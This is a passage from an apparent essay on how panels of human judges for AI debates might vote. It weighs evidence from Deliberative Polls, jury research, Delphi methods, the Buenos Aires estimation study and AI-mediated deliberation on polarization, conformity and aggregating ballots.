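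Homogenization was more common than its opposite, but it was weak. Luskin and colleagues illustrate this with a group of twenty people whose positions range from 0.2 to 1. If one person moves from 0.2 to 0.3, another moves from 1 to 0.9, and the other eighteen don't move, homogenization is 0.015, which is more than the average they observed.

These numbers are small because participants did not regularly move in the direction their group already leaned. They still changed their opinions a good deal. The average change in an individual's opinion was 0.203, or about two points out of ten, and a net change of 0.092 remained after many of these changes cancelled out.

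Sunstein worries that two panels drawn from the same public, one averaging 6 and the other 4, could move apart to 7 and 3 after conferring. If the average result from the Deliberative Polls applied to them, they would instead move closer together, to about 5.8 and 4.2.

### Why these groups did not polarize

According to Luskin and colleagues, discussion changes opinions through two processes. The first is social dynamics. People seek approval, avoid disagreement and defer to confident speakers, which should produce homogenization, polarization and domination in most groups. The second is weighing the merits, which should move people toward the attitudes they would hold after full consideration, wherever those fall on the scale.

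To predict whether weighing the merits will polarize or moderate a group, the researchers ask how people came to hold their opinions. Partisan news and like-minded friends push some people toward the ends of the scale, while inattention and ignorance keep others near the middle. Someone who chose 9 after hearing only one side will probably move toward the middle on hearing the other, and someone who chose 5 because they had never thought about the issue will probably move toward one of the ends. If these two influences are about equally strong, weighing the merits should polarize about half of all groups and moderate the other half, which is close to what the researchers found. They suggest that the slight tilt toward moderation may arise because the influences pushing people toward the ends are a little stronger than those keeping them near the middle.

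Luskin and colleagues also credit the design of the events. Formats that ask for a consensus, or take public votes along the way, sometimes produce strong homogenization and polarization. But because all 21 polls followed the same basic design, the data can't show which feature made the difference. They propose experiments that vary one feature at a time.

Their results are good evidence against strong social pressure, which should have pushed far more than half of the groups toward an extreme. They are weaker evidence that participants weighed the merits. If a slanted briefing moved every group one point toward the same side, groups that already leaned that way would count as polarizing and groups that leaned the other way as moderating. Over many groups and issues, the average shift toward an extreme could still be near zero. The same could happen if the more eloquent of two AI debaters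 swayed every panel.

### Do advantaged participants dominate?

Advantaged and disadvantaged participants in the 21 polls moved toward each other, and by each separate measure of advantage, the advantaged moved slightly further. On average, the groups did not move toward the opinions of their advantaged members.

Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, analyzed transcripts from five American Deliberative Polls with 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Four of the five took place online, by voice only. Unlike male and female jurors, men and women did not differ significantly in how long they spoke, how many words they used or how many statements they made. When the topic was health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13.

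People can get equal time and still have unequal influence, so Siu also checked whether groups moved closer to the initial opinions of advantaged members. If those members had no special influence, groups would move toward their opinions about half the time. Groups moved toward the average opinion of men 51.5 percent of the time, of people with higher incomes 52.6 percent, of white participants 48.4 percent and of college graduates 54.2 percent. The figure for college graduates varied most, reaching 71.4 percent in one poll. Siu found no sign that people who talked more had more influence. The educated were also no better at justifying their views, and groups with more educated members offered fewer reasons for their opinions.

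O'Flynn and Sood are less satisfied in *What Would Dahl Say?*, which assesses Deliberative Polls by the political theorist Robert Dahl's criteria for a democratic process, including an equal opportunity for everyone to be heard. They point out that many participants in two online polls hardly spoke, and that people who knew more about the issues spoke far more than people who knew less. They also cite earlier work by Siu in which women and less educated people spoke less, although the differences disappeared once Siu adjusted for prior knowledge and other background characteristics. The adjustment helps to explain the silence but doesn't make up for it when the question is about values, because a judge who knows little about runaways may still have values that the rest of the panel should hear about.

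The evidence suggests that moderators and random assignment can prevent some members from regularly dominating discussion, as researchers have found on juries. These measures don't guarantee equality on any particular panel, where one forceful member can still sway eight others.

### America in One Room

The Dallas event tested the method on some of the most divisive issues in American politics. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend. On 26 of them, most Democrats who took a position began on one side and most Republicans on the other, and at least 15 percent of each party had chosen the most extreme rating on their side. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times.

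The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The control group barely changed. Compared with it, Democrats and Republicans ended up significantly closer, or on the same side, on 20 proposals. These are the average ratings for six of them, before and after:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before they apply to live in the US | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
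| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

On immigration, Republicans changed their views the most. The share who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent. On the economy, Democrats changed the most. They worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different costs, and their support for the newborn bonds fell from 62 to 21 percent. On the Green New Deal, the parties moved slightly further apart.

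Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved inward on all 26 proposals. They could only move inward, but they moved significantly more than people in the control group who started at the same positions. Participants' feelings toward the other party warmed by 13 to 14 points on a 100-point scale.

Fishkin and colleagues focus on the gap between the parties, which can shrink while the whole group becomes more extreme. On the trade agreement, the gap shrank, but both parties moved toward support, and the midpoint between their averages rose from 5.7 to about 7.4. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans that shifted in this way would have polarized. The choice of issues also matters, since the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply.

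### What lasted, and newer polls

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months after Dallas. The participants had gone much of the way back to their original positions on the issues, and after accounting for the control group, there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy views.

The researchers don't think this undermines Deliberative Polls as a way to consult the public, because the polls are meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterward, people forget some of what they heard and return to their usual friends and news. This defense also applies to a panel of judges, who vote right after they talk. But the reversal makes it harder to tell whether the Dallas opinions were closer to what people would think on full reflection. Participants could have drifted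 back because they forgot good reasons or because the group no longer influenced them.

A year later, shortly before the 2020 election, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening" in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and grew more confident that their opinions were worth hearing. Most of the unexplained difference came from people who had started between 3 and 5 on a ten-point scale from liberal to conservative. The result suggests that a weekend of deliberation can affect how people take part in politics, but it is only indirect evidence about the quality of their opinions on the issues.

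Newer events follow the same model. Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization* reports on 175 voters who met for a weekend in Philadelphia. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25 to 50 percent, and support for free college tuition fell from 59 to 47 percent. The announcement compares participants only with their own earlier answers, so it is weaker evidence than the Dallas results.

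The method was applied to AI policy in October 2025. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a Deliberative Poll on a Colorado law that regulates algorithms used for decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. Participants considered policy proposals but did not watch AI systems debate them.

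### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion could also help when a panel has more than two options. Imagine that the nine citizens must choose among three policies for the model: tell the parents at once, wait a day so that the teenager can tell them first, or keep the secret. Their rankings are as follows:

- Three judges: tell, wait, keep
- Three judges: wait, keep, tell
- Three judges: keep, tell, wait

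Six of the nine prefer telling to waiting, six prefer waiting to keeping the secret, and six prefer keeping the secret to telling. Whichever policy the company picks, a majority would rather have a different one. Social choice theorists call this a majority cycle.

With an odd number of voters, cycles cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked. This means that everyone can place the options along the same line, here from most to least protective, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. The last three judges don't fit this pattern because they rank waiting, the middle option, last. If discussion persuades them that waiting a day is closer to keeping the secret than telling at once is, they will switch to keep, wait, tell. Waiting then beats each alternative by six votes to three, even though no judge has changed their first choice.

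In 2013, Christian List, Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea on data from Deliberative Polls. For each issue, they found the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. That share rises from six in nine to nine in nine in the example, and it tended to rise after deliberation in the polls too. The increase was larger on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants apparently came to see the dispute in the same terms, but agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

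Conferring helps prevent cycles, which is an advantage if a company wants to compare several policies, particularly unfamiliar ones. This doesn't apply to a single AI debate, since a majority vote between two answers can't produce a cycle.

### Persuasion or conformity

When a panel's ratings move closer together, the judges may have persuaded each other or may simply have drifted toward the group. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these by checking whether people change places in the ranking. Suppose three judges begin at 3, 7 and 9. If they end at 5, 7 and 8, they are still in the same order, as expected if everyone drifted toward the middle. If they end at 7, 5 and 8, the panel has the same set of ratings, but the first two judges have switched order, which a general drift toward the middle would not explain.

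The researchers measure this with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that reverse it. Tau is 1 in the first case and one third in the second. They applied it to two online Deliberative Polls organized with Meta. The 2022 poll, about the metaverse, had 6,342 respondents in 32 countries, and the 2023 poll, about generative AI, had 1,529. The organizers randomly assigned people either to deliberate or just to answer the surveys. Those who deliberated changed places more than the control group on 97 percent of the questions in the 2022 poll and 93 percent in the 2023 poll.

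The control groups' opinions consistently converged, even though they had only answered the same questions twice, without discussing them. Discussion may therefore not have caused some of the slight convergence in the 21 earlier polls. Among people who deliberated, opinions converged on some questions and spread out on others.

Goyal and colleagues also studied a third event, with 617 participants in 116 groups, for which they could link transcripts to opinions. They used a language model to label 6,232 statements by the side each supported, how well the speaker justified it and whether it added anything new. Groups moved toward the side that got more support in their discussion, especially when speakers gave better justifications. Novelty made no comparable difference. These are correlations, but they fit the view that reasons matter. They also suggest that a panel's verdict would depend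 partly on which side happened to have more support among its members.

The events used an online platform that a company could adapt for panels. An automated moderator manages the speaking queue for groups of about five to twelve people and limits each turn to 45 seconds. Meeting this way would cost much less than flying judges to Dallas.

### Objections to the evidence

Random sampling works only if the people selected attend. In the 14 Deliberative Polls that O'Flynn and Sood examined, about three quarters of those invited did not attend. Attendance ranged from nearly 92 percent at a local event in China to 12 percent in Greece and 4.1 percent in Argentina. Those who came typically knew more about politics than those who stayed away. In Dallas, the participants did not differ significantly from the control group on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and the two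 groups began with similar views of people who disagreed with them.

Low turnout makes it risky to treat a Deliberative Poll as the voice of the public, but it is a weak reason to prefer independent voting, because judges who vote independently also have to agree to take part. Conferring is worse on this count only to the extent that it takes more time and so loses more people who are busy or uninterested.

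Another concern is that much of the evidence comes from people who developed the method. Fishkin directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and co-wrote the study of 21 polls, and Siu is the lab's associate director. The data for that study and for the America in One Room follow-up are public, so outsiders can check the calculations, but they can less easily check how organizers chose the issues or wrote the briefings. O'Flynn and Sood call the preparation of briefing materials "woefully opaque" and want organizers to disclose which experts they consulted and whether any had a veto. Their criticism carries extra weight because Sood also worked on the study of 21 polls and both support deliberation in principle. When a panel judges an AI debate, the same concern applies to whoever sets the rules and trains the debaters.

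Participants may also want to please their hosts. The final questionnaire is confidential, but the organizers still read it, and people who have spent a pleasant weekend at the organizers' expense might report more open-mindedness than they feel. This may have inflated the warmer feelings between the parties in Dallas, but it is a less likely explanation for the changes on specific policies, because it is not obvious which changes participants would have thought the organizers wanted. They moved left on immigration and right on the economy. A guess that the organizers hoped to see them meet in the middle would not explain why Democrats moved further from the middle on refugees and Republicans moved further from it on the newborn bonds.

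Differences in how the two surveys are conducted can also make opinions appear to change. O'Flynn and Sood note that organizers usually conduct the first survey by phone, when people are less motivated to answer carefully, and the last one on paper, with people who have just spent days on the topic. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. If this is more common on the phone, opinions will appear to shift when only the quality of the answers has improved. A control group helps only if it takes the surveys in the same formats. A panel of judges could avoid the problem by giving both ratings on the same form, an hour apart.

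### Changed opinions and better ones

Even if every measured change is real, the new opinions are not necessarily better. Nobody can observe the opinions people would hold after full consideration, so advocates of conferring have to rely on indirect signs, such as learning. Participants in Deliberative Polls learn a fair number of relevant facts on average. They learn more in groups whose members know more or disagree more, so O'Flynn and Sood object that random assignment gives people unequal chances to learn. The quality of discussion on a panel of nine would likewise depend on which judges the company drew.

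O'Flynn and Sood suggest surveying participants several times during a discussion as a partial test of whether they are approaching the opinions they would hold with full information. If they are, their ratings should change less and less. A company could ask its judges for private ratings every twenty minutes. If the ratings were still changing when time ran out, that would be a sign that the judges needed longer. Settled ratings would be more ambiguous, since opinions also stop changing once one-sided persuasion has had its full effect. The test's usefulness therefore depends on how balanced the arguments the judges heard were.

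## The case for voting, discussing and voting again

Advocates of vote-discuss-vote think a company can let its judges learn from each other and still find out what each of them thought alone.

Suppose one of the nine citizens misreads the transcript, thinks the model would call the police instead of the parents, and rates telling a 3. In the discussion, another judge points to the right passage, and the first judge raises the rating to 7. A third judge, who started at 4, gets tired of arguing against seven people and stops objecting, but still rates telling a 4 on the second ballot. If the panel had to announce a joint verdict, both the first and third judges would seem to have changed their minds, but the two private ballots show that only the first did.

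Jury research offers some evidence that discussion corrects errors. *Waiving jury deliberation* (Poama, 2020) cites a study by Salerno and McCauley in which jurors got better at detecting flawed expert testimony after deliberating. The effect was larger for jurors who had not been motivated to follow the testimony. The researchers could not tell whether these jurors had started to think harder or had given in to more active colleagues. A private ballot after discussion helps distinguish between these explanations.

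### Delphi and estimate-talk-estimate

Hedden considers the Delphi method as one alternative to jury deliberation. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the early 1950s. Group members first give their judgments anonymously. The organizer then shows everyone a summary, and they all judge again, still anonymously. The standard version stops after this second round, but the organizer can add more. The organizer then counts the votes or averages the ratings from the last round.

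The nine citizens might learn that the panel's ratings ran from 3 to 10, with an average of 7 and two judges against telling. Nobody would know who the two were, so nobody could pressure them. All nine answer at the same time, so there is no first speaker to start an information cascade. The judges don't have to meet, which makes larger panels practical.

Hedden cites several studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than both free discussion and a simple average of first judgments, and one from 1973 in which they did poorly. But numbers alone are more useful when there is a right answer. Someone who learns that eight other people guessed a tower was much taller has good reason to raise their own guess. Learning that the panel's average is 7 gives a judge no new reason to care less about the teenager's trust, though the judge may shift anyway, as people did in Teger and Pruitt's experiment.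 For a contested value question, it would be better to circulate the judges' written reasons without the numbers.

In a variant called estimate-talk-estimate, group members see the summary, discuss the reasons for their judgments and then judge again. Hedden says it has worked well in many contexts, but warns that talking could bring back many of the problems of ordinary deliberation. Although the ratings stay anonymous, the rest of the group can see who defends an unpopular position aloud.

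### Four groups against 1,400 people

The most striking evidence for the procedure comes from a 2015 TEDx event in Buenos Aires, described in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017). A speaker asked an audience of 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People had 20 seconds to write down each estimate. They then formed groups of five, each with a sixth person who recorded the answers without joining the discussion. The groups had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

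The researchers compared the three stages using the 280 groups with complete data, which contained 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Individuals' final private estimates had 31 percent less error than their first estimates. Averages of these final estimates were also generally more accurate than averages of the same groups' joint answers, although this varied by question.

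Answering a second time without discussion reduced the error of the averages by less than 3 percent on the four questions that the groups had not discussed. The groups also seem to have done more than compromise, since seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, all produced worse answers than the groups did. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the main way they had reached agreement.

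A single group had no such advantage, since one group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first estimates. To see why several groups can beat a huge crowd when one can't, imagine a question whose true answer is 100:

- The crowd's first estimates average 80. Adding more people cancels out their individual errors but not the shared one, so even a huge crowd is off by 20.
- Group answers average 90, so their shared error is only 10, but they typically stray from 90 by 30 in either direction. One group is typically off by about 32.
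- Averaging four groups halves the random part of the error to 15 and leaves the shared part at 10. The typical error is the square root of 15² + 10², or about 18, which beats the huge crowd.

Navajas and colleagues found that group answers had a smaller shared error than the average of members' first estimates. They also found that opinions converged within each group while the groups moved further apart.

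UK AISI cites this experiment when it asks whether people who rate AI outputs should discuss them first. The result holds for general-knowledge questions, such as one about the Eiffel Tower, where the researchers note that people can easily judge whether the group's answer is correct. Discussing a contested value question might bring judges closer to the attitudes they would hold after full consideration, but this experiment can't establish that.

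### Why separate groups stay independent

When five people talk, their later estimates are no longer independent of each other. But if the groups don't hear each other's discussions, one group's mistake can't spread to another, so the groups remain independent apart from anything they all read or already believed. This is why Navajas and colleagues got better results when they took each revised estimate from a different group. Five such estimates were more accurate than the average of all the first estimates in the auditorium.

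A company can get more information from nine judges by splitting them into three groups of three that don't communicate with each other. If conferring produces a correlation of 0.25 between judges' ratings, one panel of nine gives as much information about the public as three independent judges. With three separate groups, each judge's rating correlates with only two others, so the nine ratings are worth 9 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 6 independent ones. Even if the judges within each group agreed completely, the company would still have three independent opinions.

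Splitting also helps in Sunstein's example, where two panels that average 6 and 4 move apart to 7 and 3, but their combined average stays at 5. But averaging cancels only shifts in opposite directions. If most of the public leans toward telling the parents, most of the groups will too, and all of them may drift further the same way.

Small groups are also more likely to be enclaves. On a question where 80 percent of the public leans one way, about 51 percent of three-person groups come entirely from that side, compared with 13 percent of nine-person panels. The company could use the first ballot to form mixed groups. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used participants' initial positions to form 391 groups of three, aiming for at least one supporter and one opponent in each. But their recruits leaned so heavily one way on public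 broadcasting that 53 percent of the groups on that topic had nobody from the other side. The nine citizens who split 7–2 would have the same problem, because they have only two dissenters to spread across three groups.

### The Habermas Machine

Judges can also exchange views in writing through a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants rate their positions on the issues before and after using it, and they never talk to each other directly. For each question, a group of about five people goes through these steps in roughly 15 minutes:

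1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system keeps the winner of this simulated election. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), each election has 16 drafts, and the system repeats the process until it has four winners.
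3. The members rank these statements themselves and privately write criticisms of the one that comes out on top.
4. The system drafts revised statements in response. The members rank those too, and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Their own positions also converged. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Positions did not converge in a comparison experiment where people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. This suggests that the mediation caused the convergence. A company that wants its judges to hear each other's reasons but remain a diverse sample might therefore prefer to circulate the opinions without a mediator.

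The machine didn't prevent shifts toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with some disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent, and ratings overall moved toward the majority's side. This looks like group polarization, even though the revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK, produced a more encouraging result. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Polarization alone would not usually turn a minority position into a majority one. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a shared shift could come from anything all the groups had in common,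 including the mediator. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the mediator's statements leaned toward the side that gained support and found no evidence that this explained the shifts.

Whoever designs an AI mediator has some influence over the judges. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that designers could change the rule for combining rankings to amplify minority voices. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand such design choices. A company that trained the debaters and also supplied the mediator would influence the judges through both.

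Looking for common ground may be the wrong goal for a panel. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues compared two AI facilitators in discussions of Dutch climate policy, with participants giving private ratings before and after. One facilitator summarized the discussion and looked for common ground, and two of its four groups became more extreme. The other introduced perspectives missing from the conversation, and most of its groups became more moderate. The study had only 16 participants, all students, so the results are at best a hint. They fit persuasive arguments theory, which predicts that a group will polarize less if someone supplies the arguments it lacks.

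AI can also help before the discussion starts. In Li and colleagues' experiment, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Their later discussions scored higher on a quality index than those of people who had watched an unrelated video or reflected alone in writing. People who used the chatbot mostly changed their opinions while reflecting, while the others mostly changed theirs during the discussion. The researchers could see this only because they had asked for private ratings at three points. A company that held just two ballots would credit the discussion with changes that solitary reflection might have produced.

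### When the two ballots disagree

A panel that votes twice can reach two different verdicts. Suppose that another nine citizens give these ratings:

- First ballot: 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 (average 5.4, with a 5–4 vote for telling)
- Second ballot: 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 7, 7, 8 (average 4.9, with a 6–3 vote against)

The simplest rule is to count the second ballot and keep the first only as a record. This makes sense if the company chose discussion because it trusts considered opinions more than first reactions, and the Buenos Aires results support the rule for factual questions. But if a forceful speaker swayed the two judges who moved from 6 to 4, the rule lets that speaker decide the verdict.

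Averaging the two ballots halves the effect of the discussion, whether good or bad. Hedden cites research by Herzog and Hertwig in which people made more accurate estimates by averaging two of their own, preferably with the second made after a delay or after considering the opposite view. This supports averaging on factual questions. On a question of values, it is harder to justify giving half the weight to an opinion that a judge has since abandoned for good reasons. The company would also have to specify whether it averages ratings or votes. In this example, the average of all 18 ratings is 5.2, which narrowly favors telling, but the 18 votes are 10–8 against.

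The company could instead refer the debate to a new panel whenever the verdict changes, since a reversal may be a sign that the question is close or that something unusual happened in the discussion. This costs more, and the new panel may be just as divided. It would also miss a shift from 7–2 to 9–0, because the verdict stays the same. To catch those shifts, the company could also refer a debate when the vote share or average rating changes by more than a set amount.

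Whichever rule the company prefers, it should choose before it sees any ballots. Otherwise it could count whichever ballot gave the answer it wanted.

### Panels that confer and panels that don't

Poama considers the evidence on jury deliberation too mixed to justify either abolishing or requiring it, and would let each defendant choose. An AI debate has no defendant to make that choice, but a company that is equally unsure could randomly assign some panels to confer and others to vote without discussion, and have all of them judge the same debates.

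The panels that don't confer should also vote twice, with a pause in between. People sometimes change their answers when asked again, even if they haven't talked to anyone, as the control groups in Meta's online Deliberative Polls did. Without this comparison, researchers can't tell how much of the change in a conferring panel's votes came from discussion.

One debate would reveal little, because if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.2, the averages of two independent nine-person panels typically differ by about a point through chance alone. Averaged over fifty debates, the chance difference shrinks to about 0.15 points, or somewhat more if conferring makes the panels' averages more variable. The company should also check how far each panel moved toward the side it already favored, because the overall average may not change if some panels polarize upward and others downward.

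Hedden reports a related proposal by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who objects to jury trials because jurors who deliberate are not independent. Dawkins would have two juries deliberate separately and would require guilty verdicts from both to convict. If each jury independently convicted an innocent person 10 percent of the time, both would do so only 1 percent of the time. But more guilty people would also go free. If each jury independently convicted a guilty person 90 percent of the time, both would do so only 81 percent of the time. Hedden finds it odd that Dawkins keeps deliberation at all.

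Criminal courts can accept that drawback because they consider it worse to convict the innocent than to acquit the guilty. It is less clear which error is worse in the teenager's case. If the model told the parents only when two panels both favored telling, it would keep the secret more often. The panels would also disagree often. If 60 percent of the public favored telling, two panels of nine independent judges each would both favor it about 54 percent of the time, both oppose it 7 percent of the time and split 39 percent of the time. A company that adopted Dawkins's rule would need good reasons for its default when the panels split.

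### Early votes, lasting shifts and cost

A vote before discussion can make the discussion worse. A judge who has told eight people that the model in the debate should keep a secret may find it embarrassing to change sides twenty minutes later. *Inside the Jury*, a 1983 book on mock juries by Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington, distinguishes verdict-driven juries from evidence-driven ones. A verdict-driven jury takes a public vote early, and its members then argue for the side they declared. An evidence-driven jury reviews the evidence first and votes late.

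This is a good reason to keep the first ballot sealed until the end. Judges would then start by discussing the case without knowing how the votes split, as an evidence-driven jury does. Delphi and estimate-talk-estimate provide less of this protection because members see a summary of the first estimates. Even a sealed ballot might make judges feel committed to what they wrote, but the effect is probably modest. Participants in Deliberative Polls fill in a confidential questionnaire beforehand and still change their opinions a good deal.

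A private second ballot also can't undo an actual change of mind, like those in the Colorado experiment, and can only help measure the shift. The company can see from the two ballots that a panel went from 7–2 to 9–0, but not why. If it also asks judges who changed their rating to write down their reasons, it can at least check whether they mention anything from the discussion.

The remaining objection is that conferring takes more time. If reading the debate and discussing it take half an hour each, nine judges spend a total of nine hours on a verdict that would take them four and a half without conferring. If one debate in five needs a new panel that also confers, the average rises to almost eleven hours.

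The groups in Buenos Aires needed only a minute per question, but nine people will probably need longer to explain what they value and why. It would be cheaper to use vote-discuss-vote on a random tenth of debates and independent voting on the rest, which would take about 10 percent more time in total than independent voting throughout. If the two ballots rarely produce different verdicts in that tenth, the company has little reason to pay for discussion in the other debates.

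## Why some groups polarize and others moderate

Like-minded groups polarized in the Colorado experiment, while the mixed groups that Luskin and colleagues studied moderated slightly. The mix of people may not have caused the difference, because the groups also followed different rules. A company that wants its judges to confer needs to know whether a moderator and some rules are enough, or whether it also has to control who sits on each panel.

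Several experiments come closer to changing one of these things at a time:

| Topic | Groups | Briefing | Moderator | Length | Joint decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Finland | Like-minded or mixed | Yes | Yes | About 3 hours | None | Critics moderated in both kinds of group, and supporters in like-minded groups polarized slightly |
| Swedish language, Finland | Like-minded | Yes | In half the groups | 2 hours | None | Polarization only without a moderator and rules |
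| Federal budget, US | Random tables | Yes | Yes | 1 day | Set priorities | People moved toward the views of their table |
| Nuclear power, Finland | Mixed | Yes | Yes | About 3 hours | Secret ballot or joint statement | Same opinion changes under both |
| Voting, climate and economy, US students | Mostly liberal | Yes | Automated | 1.5 hours on each of 2 days | None | 7 of 12 proposals moderated |
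| Money for a refugee charity, Germany | Like-minded or mixed | No | No | Up to 15 minutes | Median or unanimous vote | Joint decisions moderated, later private choices did not |

### Who is in the group

Finnish researchers tested the effect of group composition in the spring of 2012. They surveyed a random sample of adults around the city of Turku, scored each person's attitude to immigration from 0 (most hostile) to 14 (most favorable), and left out people near the middle. They then randomly assigned critics and supporters to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four critics and four supporters. The 207 participants met in 26 groups. Everyone saw the same factual briefing, and each group had a moderator who read out rules about respecting others, giving reasons and staying open to other views.

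Critics in like-minded groups became less hostile. Their average rose from 5.05 to about 5.7, and had reached 6.15 three weeks later. If group composition were all that mattered, they should have become more hostile. Critics in mixed groups moved further, from 4.33 to 6.12, while supporters in mixed groups hardly changed. The only polarization in the experiment was among supporters in like-minded groups, who became slightly more favorable.

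This looks more like a general drift toward favoring immigration, strongest among critics who met supporters, than a general rule about like-minded groups. The cause of the drift is unclear. Participants answered 43 percent of the factual questions about immigration correctly beforehand and 63 percent afterward, but critics who learned did not shift significantly more than those who didn't. Some participants may have felt pressure to give tolerant answers, although the questionnaires were anonymous and the views of critics in like-minded groups kept shifting after they went home. The most hostile critics also tended not to attend, so the critical groups were milder than the researchers had planned.

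It would help a company to know in advance which judges are likely to polarize. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017, *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*) found no differences in social background, cognitive traits or emotional traits between people who polarized and people who moderated. People of both kinds learned during the discussion, and group pressure barely mattered. The makeup of the group did matter, and having few immigrants in a group was associated with polarization against immigration. The outcome of a panel's discussion of the teenager who plans to run away might similarly depend on whether one of the nine judges has ever run away.

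Nobody told the Finnish participants that the others in their group agreed with them, and they had no shared identity to defend. Sunstein expects larger shifts when people have such an identity. *Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* reports a United Kingdom experiment that fits this expectation. A nationally representative sample of party supporters discussed a policy issue either with their own side or in a mixed group. Those who talked with their own side ended up more polarized on the policy and more hostile to the other party than those in mixed groups. Nine strangers who have just read a debate about a chatbot and a teenager mostly lack the shared identity that party supporters have, unless the question divides them along party lines.

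The groups in both experiments were either entirely on one side or deliberately mixed. At a large American event, the makeup of groups varied across much of the range between these extremes. In June 2010, the organization AmericaSpeaks held town hall meetings about the federal deficit in 19 cities on the same day. Nearly 3,000 people sat at randomly assigned tables of about ten, so some tables happened to lean left and others right. Every table had balanced reading material and a moderator.

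The more conservative the rest of the table was, the more conservative a participant became, and the effect was similar for liberals, moderates and conservatives. The political scientists who analyzed the event concluded that the tables had not polarized, because neither conservatives at conservative tables nor liberals at liberal tables became especially extreme. They found the same pattern at a 2007 event on health care in California.

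Their conclusion is stronger than the pattern supports. If everyone moves part of the way toward their table's average, the tables become more uniform but their averages stay the same. If every table instead moves further in the direction it already leans, the averages become more extreme. In both cases, a participant at a conservative table ends up more conservative than a similar participant at a liberal one, and the effect can grow steadily with the table's leaning. The event is therefore good evidence that composition matters even with moderators and briefings, but it doesn't show whether each table's average became more extreme.

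*Does Discussion Group Composition Affect Policy Preferences?* (Farrar, Green and colleagues, 2009) reports three randomized experiments run inside Deliberative Polls in 2004 and 2005. The experiments produced little evidence that a group's political or demographic makeup affected what its members thought afterward, according to *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials. This result is hard to reconcile with the one from the budget event, which had similar safeguards.

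### Moderators and rules

The best evidence on rules comes from another Finnish experiment, held in November 2014 and reported in *Samtal om svenskan* ("Conversations about Swedish") by Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018). Swedish is Finland's second national language, and many Finnish speakers dislike having to study it at school. The researchers sorted 187 Finnish speakers into like-minded groups for or against the status of Swedish. All participants received a neutral fact sheet and talked for two hours, in person or by video.

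Half of the groups had a moderator who enforced rules. Everyone was to have a turn, listen to the others, treat them with respect and give reasons that the others could weigh. In the other half, a member of the research team followed the discussion without intervening. These are the changes in average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 14 where higher numbers are more favorable to Swedish:

| | Before | Change with moderator and rules | Change without |
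|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of Swedish | 4.15 | +0.32 | −0.25 |
| Supporters of Swedish | About 10.2 | −0.03 | +0.37 |

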